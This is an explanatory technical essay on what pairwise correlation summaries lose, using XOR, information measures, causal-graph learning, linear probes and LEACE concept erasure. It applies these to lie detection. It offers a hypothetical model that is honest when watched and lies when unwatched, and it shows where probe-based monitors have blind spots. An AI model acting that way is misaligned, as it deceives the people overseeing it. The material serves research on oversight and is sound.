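# What is lost when an AI's beliefs are compressed to pairwise correlations

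## What a pairwise summary of beliefs keeps and drops

An AI system that answers questions about the world treats some statements as true, some as false and many as more or less likely. Its beliefs depend on one another, because evidence for one statement changes how likely the others are. Probability theory describes this with a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values of a set of variables. A joint distribution soon grows too large to write down, so researchers, training methods and measuring tools often use a pairwise summary, which keeps each variable's average and the relation within each pair, but nothing about larger groups. This often loses little, but it can lose a relation entirely, including the match between what a model believes and what it says, which people who oversee AI systems want to know.

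### Probabilities, correlations and beliefs

A system's joint distribution over the statements "it rained last night" and "the street is wet" might give probability 0.28 to both being true, 0.02 to rain and a dry street, 0.10 to a wet street without rain, and 0.60 to neither. The marginal probability of rain, which ignores whether the street is wet, is 0.28 + 0.02 = 0.30. The marginal probability of a wet street is 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.38. The conditional probability that the street is wet given that it rained is 0.28 / 0.30, or about 0.93. Covariance is the probability that both statements are true minus what that probability would be if they were unrelated, which here is 0.28 − 0.30 × 0.38 = 0.166. Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and here it is about 0.75. If two yes/no statements have a correlation of zero, learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability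 of the other.

Philosophers call a degree of belief of this kind a credence. Chalmers (2025) uses the term in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, which argues that understanding an AI system requires knowing its attitudes to whole propositions. It is unsettled whether language models have credences at all. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that something inside a model is belief-like to the degree that it meets several requirements. One requirement is that it roughly obeys the axioms of probability and extends to combinations of sentences. For example, a method that measures belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two sentences joined by "and". This is close to requiring a joint distribution, because the separate probabilities of two statements do not determine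 the probability that both are true.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's default belief as the stance its ordinary assistant persona consistently takes when it has no incentive to lie. They verify it by sampling five answers to each question. From here on, "belief" has this meaning. The definition can fail because, as Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) warn in *Did you lie?*, several different states of belief may produce identical behaviour.

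### Counting what goes missing

With *n* yes/no statements there are 2ⁿ combinations of answers. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so the joint distribution has 2ⁿ − 1 free numbers, the count given in *Structure Learning and Parameter Estimation for Graphical Models* (2023). A pairwise summary has *n* averages and one number for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, for a total of n(n + 1)/2.

| Statements | Joint distribution | Pairwise summary | Dropped |
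|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 55 | 968 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 210 | 1,048,365 |

At 300 statements, the joint distribution would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, so everyone has to compress it. Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded groups of ten nerve cells in the retina for *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*. Their counts match the third row of the table, with 55 parameters for 1,024 possible firing patterns. They point out that infinitely many models fit the same pairwise correlations. They chose the pairwise maximum-entropy model, which is the least committed joint distribution that matches given averages and pairwise correlations. For binary variables, physicists call it the Ising model.

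These counts measure how much could be lost, but the actual loss may be far smaller. If all 968 dropped numbers for ten statements take the values that the pairwise maximum-entropy model predicts, dropping them loses no information. Any loss comes from higher-order interactions, which are dependences among three or more variables that no set of pairwise relations accounts for.

### The XOR table

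A staircase lamp has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, wired so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") function, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Someone who knows the wiring but has not seen the switches might hold these beliefs, with probability zero for every combination not listed.

| Top switch up | Bottom switch up | Lamp on | Probability |
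|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1/4 |
| no | yes | yes | 1/4 |
| yes | no | yes | 1/4 |
| yes | yes | no | 1/4 |

In the two rows where the top switch is up, the lamp is on in one and off in the other. The same is true of the two rows where the switch is down, so knowing the top switch's position leaves the lamp at fifty-fifty. Knowing the bottom switch's position doesn't help predict the lamp either, and neither switch's position helps predict the other's. All three pairwise correlations are zero, even though any two columns determine the third.

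Medina-Mardones, Rosas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hyperharmonic analysis for the study of high-order information-theoretic signals* that if a third coin is the XOR of two fair ones, the pairwise statistics are the same as for three independent coins. Schneidman, Still and colleagues calculate in *Network information and connected correlations* that each pair in the XOR table shares no information, while the three variables together share one bit. A pairwise summary can still preserve some three-variable rules. With AND, which is true only when both inputs are true, each input shares about 0.31 bits with the output, and the three variables together add nothing beyond what the pairs contain. XOR remains invisible to a pairwise summary when it has more inputs. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) proves that for an XOR of three inputs, every pairwise interaction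 term is zero and the whole signal is in the three-way interaction.

The correlation between the top switch and the lamp is zero only when the bottom switch is up half the time. Suppose the bottom switch is up nine nights out of ten. The lamp is then on 10 percent of the time when the top switch is up and 90 percent of the time when it is down. The pairwise summary now contains a strong negative correlation, and a reader would naturally conclude that raising the top switch turns the lamp off. But on the one night in ten when the bottom switch is down, raising the top switch turns the lamp on.

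### Believing and saying

The switches can stand for "the model believes the statement" and "the model asserts the statement", and the lamp for "the model is lying". We assume a model that does not assert the statement asserts its negation. The model is then lying when exactly one of the switches is on, so the label "lie" is the XOR of belief and assertion.

Working definitions in the field have this form. *Telling FIBS* (2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a false statement that the model believes is false. The lie-detection case in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. Both definitions compare the reply with what the model believes or otherwise answers, because a false statement that the model believes is a mistake, not a lie. The dataset that von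 Klinski and colleagues built nearly reproduces the lamp table. It pairs an honest and a false answer to each yes/no question, and the procedure that generated the questions aimed for equal numbers with true answers of yes and no. To the extent that the balance held, a "yes" on its own doesn't indicate whether the model lied.

A pairwise summary keeps the correlation between what a model believes and what it asserts, which shows how often the two agree across many statements. It can lose the circumstance on which honesty depends. For example, a model might be honest whenever an overseer is watching and lie whenever nobody is. If someone is watching 90 percent of the time and the model believes half of the statements are true, belief and assertion have a correlation of 0.8, while watching has zero correlation with either. The summary then shows that the model is honest nine times out of ten,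 but not that it lies only when unwatched. If someone watches only half the time, the correlation between belief and assertion also falls to zero, and the summary is the same as for a model that answers by tossing a coin.

This matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Chalmers argues that safety work requires understanding an AI's goals and its model of the world, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that one reason to measure belief is to detect deception. An overseer checking whether a model believes what it says is examining the relation between two variables, the model's belief and its statement. To learn when that relation breaks down, the overseer has to consider a third variable.

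### Looking inside the network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer while processing an input. There is usually one vector per token, with thousands of coordinates. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, for example, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) collect the vectors for all the tokens of a prompt at one layer near the middle of Google's model.

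In this field, a feature is a property of the input that someone can read from a network's activations. Many features seem to correspond to directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. The further the activation vector extends along it, the more strongly the network represents the input as being about the bridge. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also requires a feature to have a causal influence on the model's behaviour, and describes the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

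A linear probe is a classifier that reads a property from activations by a weighted sum. If the activation is h = (h₁, …, h_d), the probe computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and compares the score with a threshold. Training consists of choosing the weights w and the constant b so that the scores fit a set of labelled examples, such as replies marked "honest" or "lie". Probes are cheap because the model has already computed the activations. That has carried them out of the laboratory: *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes their passage from analysis tool to production monitor, and the findings of Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google put into user-facing versions of Gemini to catch misuse. A blind spot in a probe can therefore be a blind spot in a working safeguard. Even a good score has a limited meaning. As Barez and colleagues stress, it shows that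 the information is present in the activations, and leaves open whether the model uses it.

Researchers often grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5. A detector that predicted the staircase lamp from the top switch alone would score 0.5 on the balanced table. A score near 0 means that the detector separates the cases very well but ranks them in the wrong order. This can happen when a probe has learned to track something that was positively correlated with the label in training but is negatively correlated with it in the test.

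### Where the compression happens

Information about larger groups of beliefs can be lost in training, in the probe or in the analyst's notes, and it is easy to misidentify where it was lost. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026), a review that ranges from ecology to physics, similarly distinguishes the mechanism that governs a system, the behaviour it produces and the representation used to describe it. An observed dependence does not by itself reveal the mechanism, and by the same reasoning, a pairwise description of a model's beliefs is not evidence that the model learned only pairwise relations.

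Older word-embedding models learned by predicting a word's context from the word, or the word from its context, and ignored word order (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). A modern language model predicts the next word from the entire sequence before it, an objective that isn't limited to pairwise correlations. If a story gives the wiring of the lamp and the position of both switches, a model that hasn't learned XOR will do badly at predicting the sentence that says whether the stairs are lit. Experiments are needed to show what a network actually learns from this objective.

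The lamp table describes relations among facts in the world, whereas a linear probe depends on relations between activation coordinates and a label. The covariances between the coordinates and the label make up the cross-covariance, and when every entry in it is zero, no linear probe beats a constant guess. If the network has computed whether the lamp is on and stores the result along its own direction, the coordinates covary with the label and a linear probe can read the answer, even though the fact is still an XOR of the switches. Conversely, a linear probe can fail on an ordinary fact. Suppose some coordinate is strongly positive or strongly negative when the fact is true and close to zero when it is false. If the two extremes are equally common, the covariance is zero, even though the coordinate is enough to tell whether the fact is true. *Understanding interdependency through complex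 information sharing* (2015) gives the general warning that a correlation matrix captures only linear relationships.

The last kind of summary is the analyst's own list or drawing. Chalmers notes that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and a list of active concepts doesn't distinguish the two. A concept bottleneck model is a network that first predicts human-named concepts and then predicts its answer from those concepts alone. Its designers fix the list of concepts in advance, and Barez and colleagues note that accuracy suffers when the list omits something relevant.

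Only some graphs keep XOR. According to *Higher-Order Interactions and Their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence beyond Shannon-Information* (2022), an ordinary graph cannot represent a higher-order dependency structure, which calls for a hypergraph, where one edge may join three or more nodes. But Pérez-Reche observes that a graph records which elements interact but not how, so a rule attached to a node may still depend on the joint state of all its neighbours. In the lamp example, the graph has an arrow from each switch to the lamp. If the analyst labels each arrow with a correlation, both labels are zero. If the analyst instead attaches to the lamp a table of its probability of being on for each of the four switch settings, the graph becomes a Bayesian network and represents the wiring exactly. This takes six numbers, four for the lamp and one for each switch, which is as many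 as the pairwise summary that loses the wiring.

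## What the mathematics of probability shows is lost

A simple family of distributions isolates the one number that a pairwise summary of three yes/no statements drops. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each equal +1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, and let

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (1 + t x₁x₂x₃) / 8

for some number t between −1 and 1. At t = 0 the statements behave like three independent fair coins. At t = −1 only combinations with a product of −1 can occur, and these are the four rows of the lamp table. At t = 1 the wiring is the opposite, and the lamp is on when the switches match.

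Adding the probabilities for x₃ = +1 and x₃ = −1 gives the distribution of the first two statements alone. The terms containing t cancel, leaving 1/4 for each combination of x₁ and x₂. The other two pairs work the same way, so in every member of the family each statement is true half the time and every pairwise correlation is zero. But if the first two statements are true, the third is true with probability (1 + t)/2, which ranges from 0 to 1 across the family. All three are true with probability (1 + t)/8, which ranges from 0 to 1/4, and more data on pairs cannot narrow either range.

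### Three checks that fail independently in pairs

Suppose a company passes a model's outputs through three safety checks, and each check misses half of the harmful outputs. Engineers test the checks two at a time and find that the misses in each pair are independent. The formula above applies if x = +1 stands for a miss. If all three checks were fully independent, 1/8 of harmful outputs would get past all of them, but the true share could be anything from zero to 1/4.

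With better checks, the relative error can be larger. Suppose each check misses 10 percent of harmful outputs, and the misses are again pairwise independent, so any two checks both miss 1 percent. Multiplying the three miss rates predicts that 0.1 percent get past all three. But the individual and pairwise rates would be the same if 1 percent of harmful outputs got past all three checks and each check missed another 9 percent that the other two caught. The true rate would then be ten times the prediction. If each check missed only 1 percent, the same pattern would make the true rate a hundred times the prediction.

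Pairwise figures put much tighter limits on the chance that at least one check misses. In the 10 percent example, that chance must lie between 27 and 28 percent. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, derive the tightest upper bound on the chance that at least one event occurs, for any number of pairwise independent events. They prove that the cruder bound, which adds up the separate probabilities (30 percent here), is never more than 4/3 of theirs.

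### The best guess from pairs alone

An analyst who has only the pairwise summary still needs some joint distribution to make predictions, and the pairwise maximum-entropy model is a common choice. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ P log₂ P

where the sum runs over all combinations. Three yes/no variables have at most 3 bits of entropy. Only the uniform distribution, which gives each of the eight combinations a probability of 1/8, reaches that maximum. It also matches the averages and correlations of the whole family, so it is the pairwise maximum-entropy model for every value of t.

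The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the error of using a model Q when the true distribution is P:

D = Σ P log₂(P/Q)

At t = 1, four combinations each have a true probability of 1/4, but the model gives each 1/8. The other four never occur. The model misses all of the dependence, an error of 4 × 1/4 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The error shrinks quickly as the dependence weakens, to 0.19 bits at t = 0.5, when the rule holds three times out of four, and to 0.007 bits at t = 0.1.

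### Measuring synergy

Synergy is information that several variables carry together and none of them carries alone. Several measures of group dependence build on entropy. Total correlation is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. Dual total correlation is the joint entropy minus the uncertainty that remains about each variable once all the others are known:

TC = Σ H(xᵢ) − H(x₁, …, xₙ)

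DTC = H(x₁, …, xₙ) − Σ H(xᵢ | all the others)

*Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2019) defines O-information as total correlation minus dual total correlation (TC − DTC). It is zero for any two variables. In larger groups, a positive value means redundancy dominates, as when several variables are copies of one another, and a negative value means synergy dominates.

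In the lamp table each variable has 1 bit of entropy, but the three together have only 2, because any two determine the third. Total correlation is therefore 3 − 2 = 1. Each variable has zero entropy given the other two, so dual total correlation is 2 − 0 = 2, and O-information is 1 − 2 = −1. The table below compares this rule, also known as parity, with other cases. All values are in bits.

| Distribution | Total correlation | Dual total correlation | O-information | Error of the pairwise model |
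|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent coins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity (t = 1 or t = −1) | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Three copies of one fair bit | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Two fair inputs and their AND | 0.81 | 1 | −0.19 | 0 |

The AND row shows that synergy differs from what a pairwise model misses. AND has some synergy, because the two inputs together reveal more about the output than the sum of what each reveals alone. Yet the pairwise maximum-entropy model reproduces its joint distribution exactly. The last column gives what Schneidman and colleagues call connected information of order three, which is the fall in the maximum possible entropy when an observer who knows the distribution of every pair of variables also learns the distribution of every triple.

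O-information can also hide higher-order dependence, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. If three variables follow parity and three others, independent of the first three, are copies of one bit, the O-information of all six is −1 + 1 = 0.

Researchers disagree about how to divide information more finely. In partial information decomposition, the information that two sources carry about a target has four parts: a redundant part that both sources carry, a unique part for each source, and a synergistic part available only from the two together. Only three equations relate these four unknowns. In the AND case, each input shares 0.31 bits with the output, and the two together share 0.81. If the redundant part is r, each unique part is 0.31 − r and the synergy is 0.19 + r. As long as no part is negative, the synergy can be anything from 0.19 to 0.50 bits, depending on how a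 researcher defines redundancy. Parity doesn't have this ambiguity, because neither switch alone carries any information about the lamp. The redundant and unique parts are therefore zero, and the whole bit is synergy.

With three sources, there are 18 parts but only seven equations to determine them. No definition of the parts has won general agreement, and some desirable properties are incompatible. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that three of these properties cannot all hold: no part is negative, relabelling outcomes changes nothing, and information about a compound target adds up step by step. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) restates an earlier result for XOR, with all three variables together as the target. The variables contain 2 bits, but three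 parts each receive 1 bit, so the parts add up to more than the whole. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems with identical parts but different total information. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) identifies another conflict, between non-negative parts and a chain rule for the sources. A reported amount of synergy therefore often depends on the chosen decomposition, whereas the four columns of the table do not require one.

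### Which logic gates survive

The Ising model assigns an energy to each combination of values, and combinations with lower energy are more probable. Tsukiyama, Nakano and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Unit Ising Models for Logic Gate Simulation through Integer Linear Programming*, give an energy for AND, with inputs a and b and output x, each equal to +1 or −1:

E = ab − 2ax − 2bx − a − b + 2x

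The energy is −3 in the four rows where x is the AND of a and b, and either 1 or 9 in the other four. Multiplying E by a large enough constant makes the wrong rows arbitrarily improbable. No term involves more than two variables, so a pairwise model can represent AND. Reversing the signs of all three variables gives a formula for OR.

No pairwise energy can represent XOR. In the four rows of the lamp table, each variable is +1 twice and −1 twice, and so is each product of two variables. The same is true of the four rows that violate the wiring. Adding up the energies in either group cancels all the single and pairwise terms, so both groups have the same average energy. A pairwise model therefore cannot make all four correct rows more probable than all four wrong ones.

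Whitfield, Faccin and Biamonte (2012), in *Ground State Spin Logic*, examine all 16 gates with two inputs and one output. Only XOR and its negation need an extra variable. One choice is a variable u for "both inputs are true". If every variable is now 1 for true and 0 for false, the energy

E = (a + b − 2u − x)²

is zero when u is the AND of the inputs and x is their XOR, and at least 1 otherwise. Expanding the square gives products of at most two variables. For the staircase, this means adding the statement "both switches are up" to the list. The pairwise summary of the four statements then determines the joint distribution completely. The average of E depends only on averages and pairwise relations, and if that average is zero, combinations that violate the wiring must have probability zero.

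The trick extends to larger groups. Pérez-Reche describes an auxiliary variable that turns an interaction among p yes/no variables into pairwise ones, but it needs 2ᵖ states, one for every combination of their values. Leaving a variable out can make a higher-order interaction appear. Schneidman and colleagues consider a hidden variable that determines whether three visible ones follow AND or merely tend to agree. The relation is pairwise in either state of the hidden variable, but an observer who sees only the three visible variables can find a three-way interaction. Whether a set of beliefs has higher-order interactions thus depends partly on which beliefs the analyst lists.

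Adding more XOR gates can even make a pairwise model fit a network better. Suppose a second lamp is the XOR of the bottom switch and the first lamp. The second lamp is then on exactly when the top switch is up, which is a relation between two variables. Merchan and Nemenman (2015) extend this example in *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models of biological networks* and simulate random networks with only three-way or four-way interactions. Pairwise models fit best when the interactions are dense and strong enough to leave few likely states, which may be one reason they fit some measured systems well.

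### Explaining away

A smoke alarm sounds exactly when there is smoke or someone presses the test button. Suppose smoke and testing are independent, and each has a 10 percent probability at a given moment. The alarm then has a 19 percent chance of sounding, and the chance of smoke given the alarm is 10/19, or about 53 percent. If we also learn that someone is pressing the button, the chance of smoke falls back to 10 percent. The test accounts for the sound, so the alarm is no longer evidence of smoke, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

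The alarm is the OR of its two causes, so a pairwise model fitted to all three variables jointly gets this right. The pairwise probabilities show that the alarm is never silent during smoke or a test. Silence is also exactly as common as the absence of both causes, so the alarm never sounds without one of them, and the pairwise probabilities therefore determine the whole probability table.

Someone who uses the pairs one at a time gets a different answer. The alarm raises the chance of smoke to 53 percent, and the button has zero correlation with smoke, so pressing it seems to change nothing. This is a mistake because a zero correlation does not imply a zero interaction. The term ab has a coefficient of 1 in the energy for OR, although the two causes are uncorrelated. Each coefficient in a jointly fitted model describes a relation with the other variables held fixed, whereas a correlation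 averages over them.

A pairwise model captures explaining away this well only because the gate is exact. Schneidman and colleagues find that some kinds of noise in the output of an AND or OR gate introduce a three-way component, which a pairwise model cannot reproduce.

### Correlations that mislead

Suppose a model's confidence in statement A has a correlation of 0.6 with its confidence in B, and confidence in B has a correlation of 0.6 with confidence in C. It is tempting to conclude that confidence in A and C must rise and fall together. For three correlations r, s and q to be possible at all, they must satisfy

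1 + 2rsq − r² − s² − q² ≥ 0

If A and B have correlation r = 0.6, and B and C have correlation s = 0.6, the correlation q between A and C can be anything from −0.28 to 1. If A and C are related only through B, as in a linear chain, q is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but the two correlations aren't enough to show that A and C are related only in this way.

The range is narrower for yes/no statements that are each true half the time. If two such statements have a correlation of 0.6, their truth values differ in 20 percent of cases. A and C can differ only when A differs from B or B differs from C. They therefore differ in at most 40 percent of cases, so their correlation is at least 0.2. If the correlations of A with B and B with C are 0.4 instead, the correlation of A with C can be as low as −0.2.

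Conditioning on a third variable can reverse a correlation. For example, we could sort 200 answers from a model by difficulty and by whether the wording is confident.

| Questions | Confident answers correct | Hesitant answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hard | 2 of 10 (20%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| All | 74 of 100 (74%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

Overall, confident answers are correct about twice as often as hesitant ones, but among easy questions and among hard questions they are correct less often. This happens because the model in this example is usually confident about easy questions. Here too, a pairwise model fitted to all three variables would recover the direction of the relation within each level of difficulty, because the direction is the same in both. In the family at the start, by contrast, the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is t when x₃ = +1 and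 −t when x₃ = −1, and a pairwise model gives zero for both.

Pairwise figures can also be impossible to combine. Suppose a model gives each of three statements a probability of 0.5. When asked separately about each pair, it gives a probability of 0.15 that both are true, which is a correlation of −0.4. The probability that at least one statement is true would then be 1.5 − 0.45 = 1.05, plus the probability that all three are true. Since no probability can exceed 1, no joint distribution fits these answers.

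If three balanced yes/no variables have equal correlations, those correlations cannot be below −1/3. Among any three yes/no values, at least two must agree, so on average the three pairs must agree at least a third of the time. The inequality for r, s and q would not reveal the error, because it allows three equal correlations as low as −1/2. Each of the model's pairwise answers is reasonable on its own, but all three cannot be true together.

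### Learning a graph from pairwise tests

Researchers often want a graph of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Many methods for learning one from data assume faithfulness, meaning that if two variables are independent in the data, possibly after conditioning on others, the true graph separates them. In particular, independent variables have no arrow between them.

XOR violates the faithfulness assumption. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) considers two fair coins that cause a third variable through XOR, with occasional random flips. All three pairs of variables are independent. The widely used PC algorithm removes the link between two variables when it finds them independent. Another algorithm, GES, adds links one at a time, and no single link improves the fit. Both can therefore return a graph with no arrows, although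 the true graph has two. *The functional structure of cortical neuronal networks grown in vitro* gives the same warning about inferring connections between nerve cells from pairwise information.

Exact violations of faithfulness are provably vanishingly rare for broad classes of models, but Marx and colleagues cite evidence that apparent violations are surprisingly common in finite samples. If the bottom switch is up 52 percent of the time instead of 50, for example, the top switch and the lamp are no longer independent, but their correlation is only −0.04. It takes about 2,400 observations for a correlation of that size to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance.

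Their remedy modifies an existing algorithm that builds up a set of variables relevant to a target. When no single candidate is informative, the new version checks whether one becomes informative in combination with another. This finds XOR but takes more computation, since 300 variables form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. It would still miss an XOR of three inputs, because any three of the four variables involved (the inputs and the output) are independent.

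Finding the triple does not show which variable is the effect. In a balanced XOR, each variable is the XOR of the other two, so three different graphs fit equally well. Sometimes a fourth variable makes it possible to tell. If a master switch W must be on for the lamp to work, W is related to the lamp but to neither staircase switch, which identifies the lamp as the effect. If the fourth variable instead influences one of the causes, Marx and colleagues show that the causal directions can remain undetermined.

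Other methods accept that they will lose something and look for the best simple approximation. Chow and Liu (1968), in *Approximating Discrete Probability Distributions with Dependence Trees*, consider models in which each variable depends directly on at most one other. The links then form a tree, without loops. There are nⁿ⁻² possible trees for n variables, or 100 million for ten, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Chow and Liu prove that the error of a tree, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

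error = total correlation − sum of the mutual information along the tree's links

where mutual information is the number of bits that two variables share. Total correlation is the same for every tree, so the best tree is the one whose links have the most mutual information in total. To find it, the algorithm ranks all pairs by mutual information and adds links from the top of the list, skipping any that would close a loop.

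The formula gives a tree's error for each gate. For parity, every link has zero mutual information, so every tree has an error of 1 bit and the algorithm's choice among them is arbitrary. For three copies of one bit, a tree has no error because its two 1-bit links account for all 2 bits of total correlation. For AND, the best tree links each input to the output. Its error is 0.81 − 0.62 = 0.19 bits, although a jointly fitted pairwise model has no error. The tree treats the inputs as independent once the output is known, so it cannot represent explaining away. Likewise, a tree that links each cause to the smoke alarm would keep the chance of smoke at 53 percent even after we learned that someone had pressed the test button.

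In return, trees need relatively little data. *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu* proves that, for any distribution, the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal tree grows roughly with the square of the number of variables, while the number of combinations in the joint distribution grows exponentially.

Chow and Liu tested their method on hand-printed numerals, each recorded as 96 yes/no measurements. On 12,000 test numerals, a classifier that treated the measurements as independent misread 0.901 percent. Linking each measurement to the one before it reduced the error rate only to 0.829 percent, while the optimal trees reduced it to 0.417 percent. Chow and Liu fitted a separate tree for each of the ten digits, so the relation between two measurements could change from one digit to another. A single tree for all the digits would have lost this three-way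 dependence between the two measurements and the digit.

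## What a linear probe can and cannot read

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of coordinates, with no terms that combine two coordinates, so what it can learn about a label depends on how each coordinate separately varies with that label. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023), a paper about removing information from activations, proves an exact version of this claim.

### The covariance theorem

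A loss is the penalty for giving a certain score to an example with a certain label. It is convex if the penalty for the average of several scores is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises. The theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

1. For every convex loss, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, which ignores the activations. This is linear guardedness.
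2. Every class has the same mean activation.
3. The cross-covariance is zero, meaning that no activation coordinate covaries with the label.

The proof is short for a yes/no label z that equals 1 or 0. If p is the share of examples with z = 1, the covariance of coordinate hᵢ with the label is

Cov(hᵢ, z) = p(1 − p) × (mean of hᵢ when z = 1 − mean of hᵢ when z = 0)

so the second and third conditions are the same.

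If the two classes have the same mean activation, no linear probe can have a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A linear probe's average score over a class is its score at that class's mean activation, so the average is the same for both classes. Replacing every score with its class average therefore gives a constant guess, and because the loss is convex, this replacement cannot raise the expected loss.

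Conversely, suppose the class means differ. Under cross-entropy, the best constant guess gives every example the probability p. At that guess, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the weight wᵢ is −Cov(hᵢ, z). Because the class means differ, at least one of these slopes is not zero, so a small change to that weight in the right direction lowers the expected loss.

### XOR with two coordinates and with three

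Suppose an activation has one coordinate for each of two staircase switches, with +1 for up and −1 for down, and the four combinations are equally common.

| h₁ | h₂ | Lamp on | Score 1 − h₁ − h₂ | Product h₁h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | no | 3 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | 1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | 1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | no | −1 | +1 |

The mean activation is (0, 0) whether the lamp is on or off, so logistic regression sets both weights to zero and gives every case a probability of one half.

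Yet a person can choose weights by hand that get more than 50 percent accuracy. The fourth column is a linear score, and the rule "the lamp is on if the score is positive" is right in three of the four rows. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, whereas cross-entropy heavily penalises the confident mistake in the first row. The hand-set score has an average cross-entropy of 1.44 bits, compared with 1 bit for the constant guess.

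AUROC is not a convex loss. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the class means are equal. For example, suppose a coordinate is always 0 in one class, and in the other is +1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both means are zero, but a random member of the second class scores higher than a random member of the first 75 percent of the time, so the AUROC is 0.75.

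A probe may also be accurate even when its loss is barely lower than that of a constant guess. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a classifier that always gives the correct label slightly more than half the probability. At 51 percent, it is right every time, but its cross-entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss.

If the network also stores the product h₁h₂ as a third coordinate, the class means become (0, 0, −1) and (0, 0, +1), and a probe that reads only the third coordinate is perfect. A linear probe is therefore limited to pairwise correlations in the activations, but an activation can itself encode a higher-order relation in the world. Experiments would have to show whether language models store such a coordinate. In lie detection, the relevant coordinate is whether the model's belief and assertion agree. If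 a model stores only the belief and the assertion, along separate directions, a linear probe trained on a balanced set of honest and lying replies would learn nothing.

### Erasing a concept from activations

The theorem also tells an engineer how to hide an attribute from linear probes: change the activations until the class means coincide. Belrose and colleagues derive the edit that does this with the smallest average squared change, among all edits that apply one linear map and a constant shift. They call it least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE. It has three steps:

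1. Subtract the mean activation and whiten the result, which means transforming the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1.
2. Find the part of each whitened activation that lies along the directions that covary with the label. For a yes/no label there is only one such direction.
3. Undo the whitening on that part and subtract it from the original activation.

In symbols,

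r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − mean)

where W whitens, P projects onto the covarying directions and W⁺ undoes the whitening.

The whitening makes the edit smaller. In an example from *LEACE*, the first coordinate and the label are independent and each equal to +1 or −1, and the second coordinate is their sum. Setting the second coordinate to zero would hide the label, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, with an average squared change of 1.

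Belrose and colleagues tested the eraser on short biographies encoded by BERT, an older language model. After they erased gender, logistic regression could no longer predict the subject's gender better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the subject's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. They also removed linear information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models in turn. LLaMA 7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, but stayed at 0.69 when they removed the same number of random directions instead. A model therefore sometimes depends on information that a linear probe can read.

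LEACE leaves the two-coordinate XOR activations unchanged because their cross-covariance with the label is already zero, so there is no direction to remove. If the product is added as a third coordinate, LEACE sets that coordinate to zero. But its guarantee covers only linear readers, and multiplying the first two coordinates still recovers the product.

A classifier built from linear parts can read information that a single linear probe misses. On the XOR data, Ravfogel and colleagues' construction gives each of the four corners its own linear score and picks the highest, which is a nonlinear step. A second classifier then translates the winning corner into "on" or "off". They tried this on BERT representations of biographies after applying an earlier linear method for erasing gender. Ordinary linear classifiers did at most 2 percent better than always guessing the more common gender, but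 the two-stage classifier recovered gender perfectly when its first stage had four to eight classes and was trained for that purpose. A classifier trained for some other task may reveal much less.

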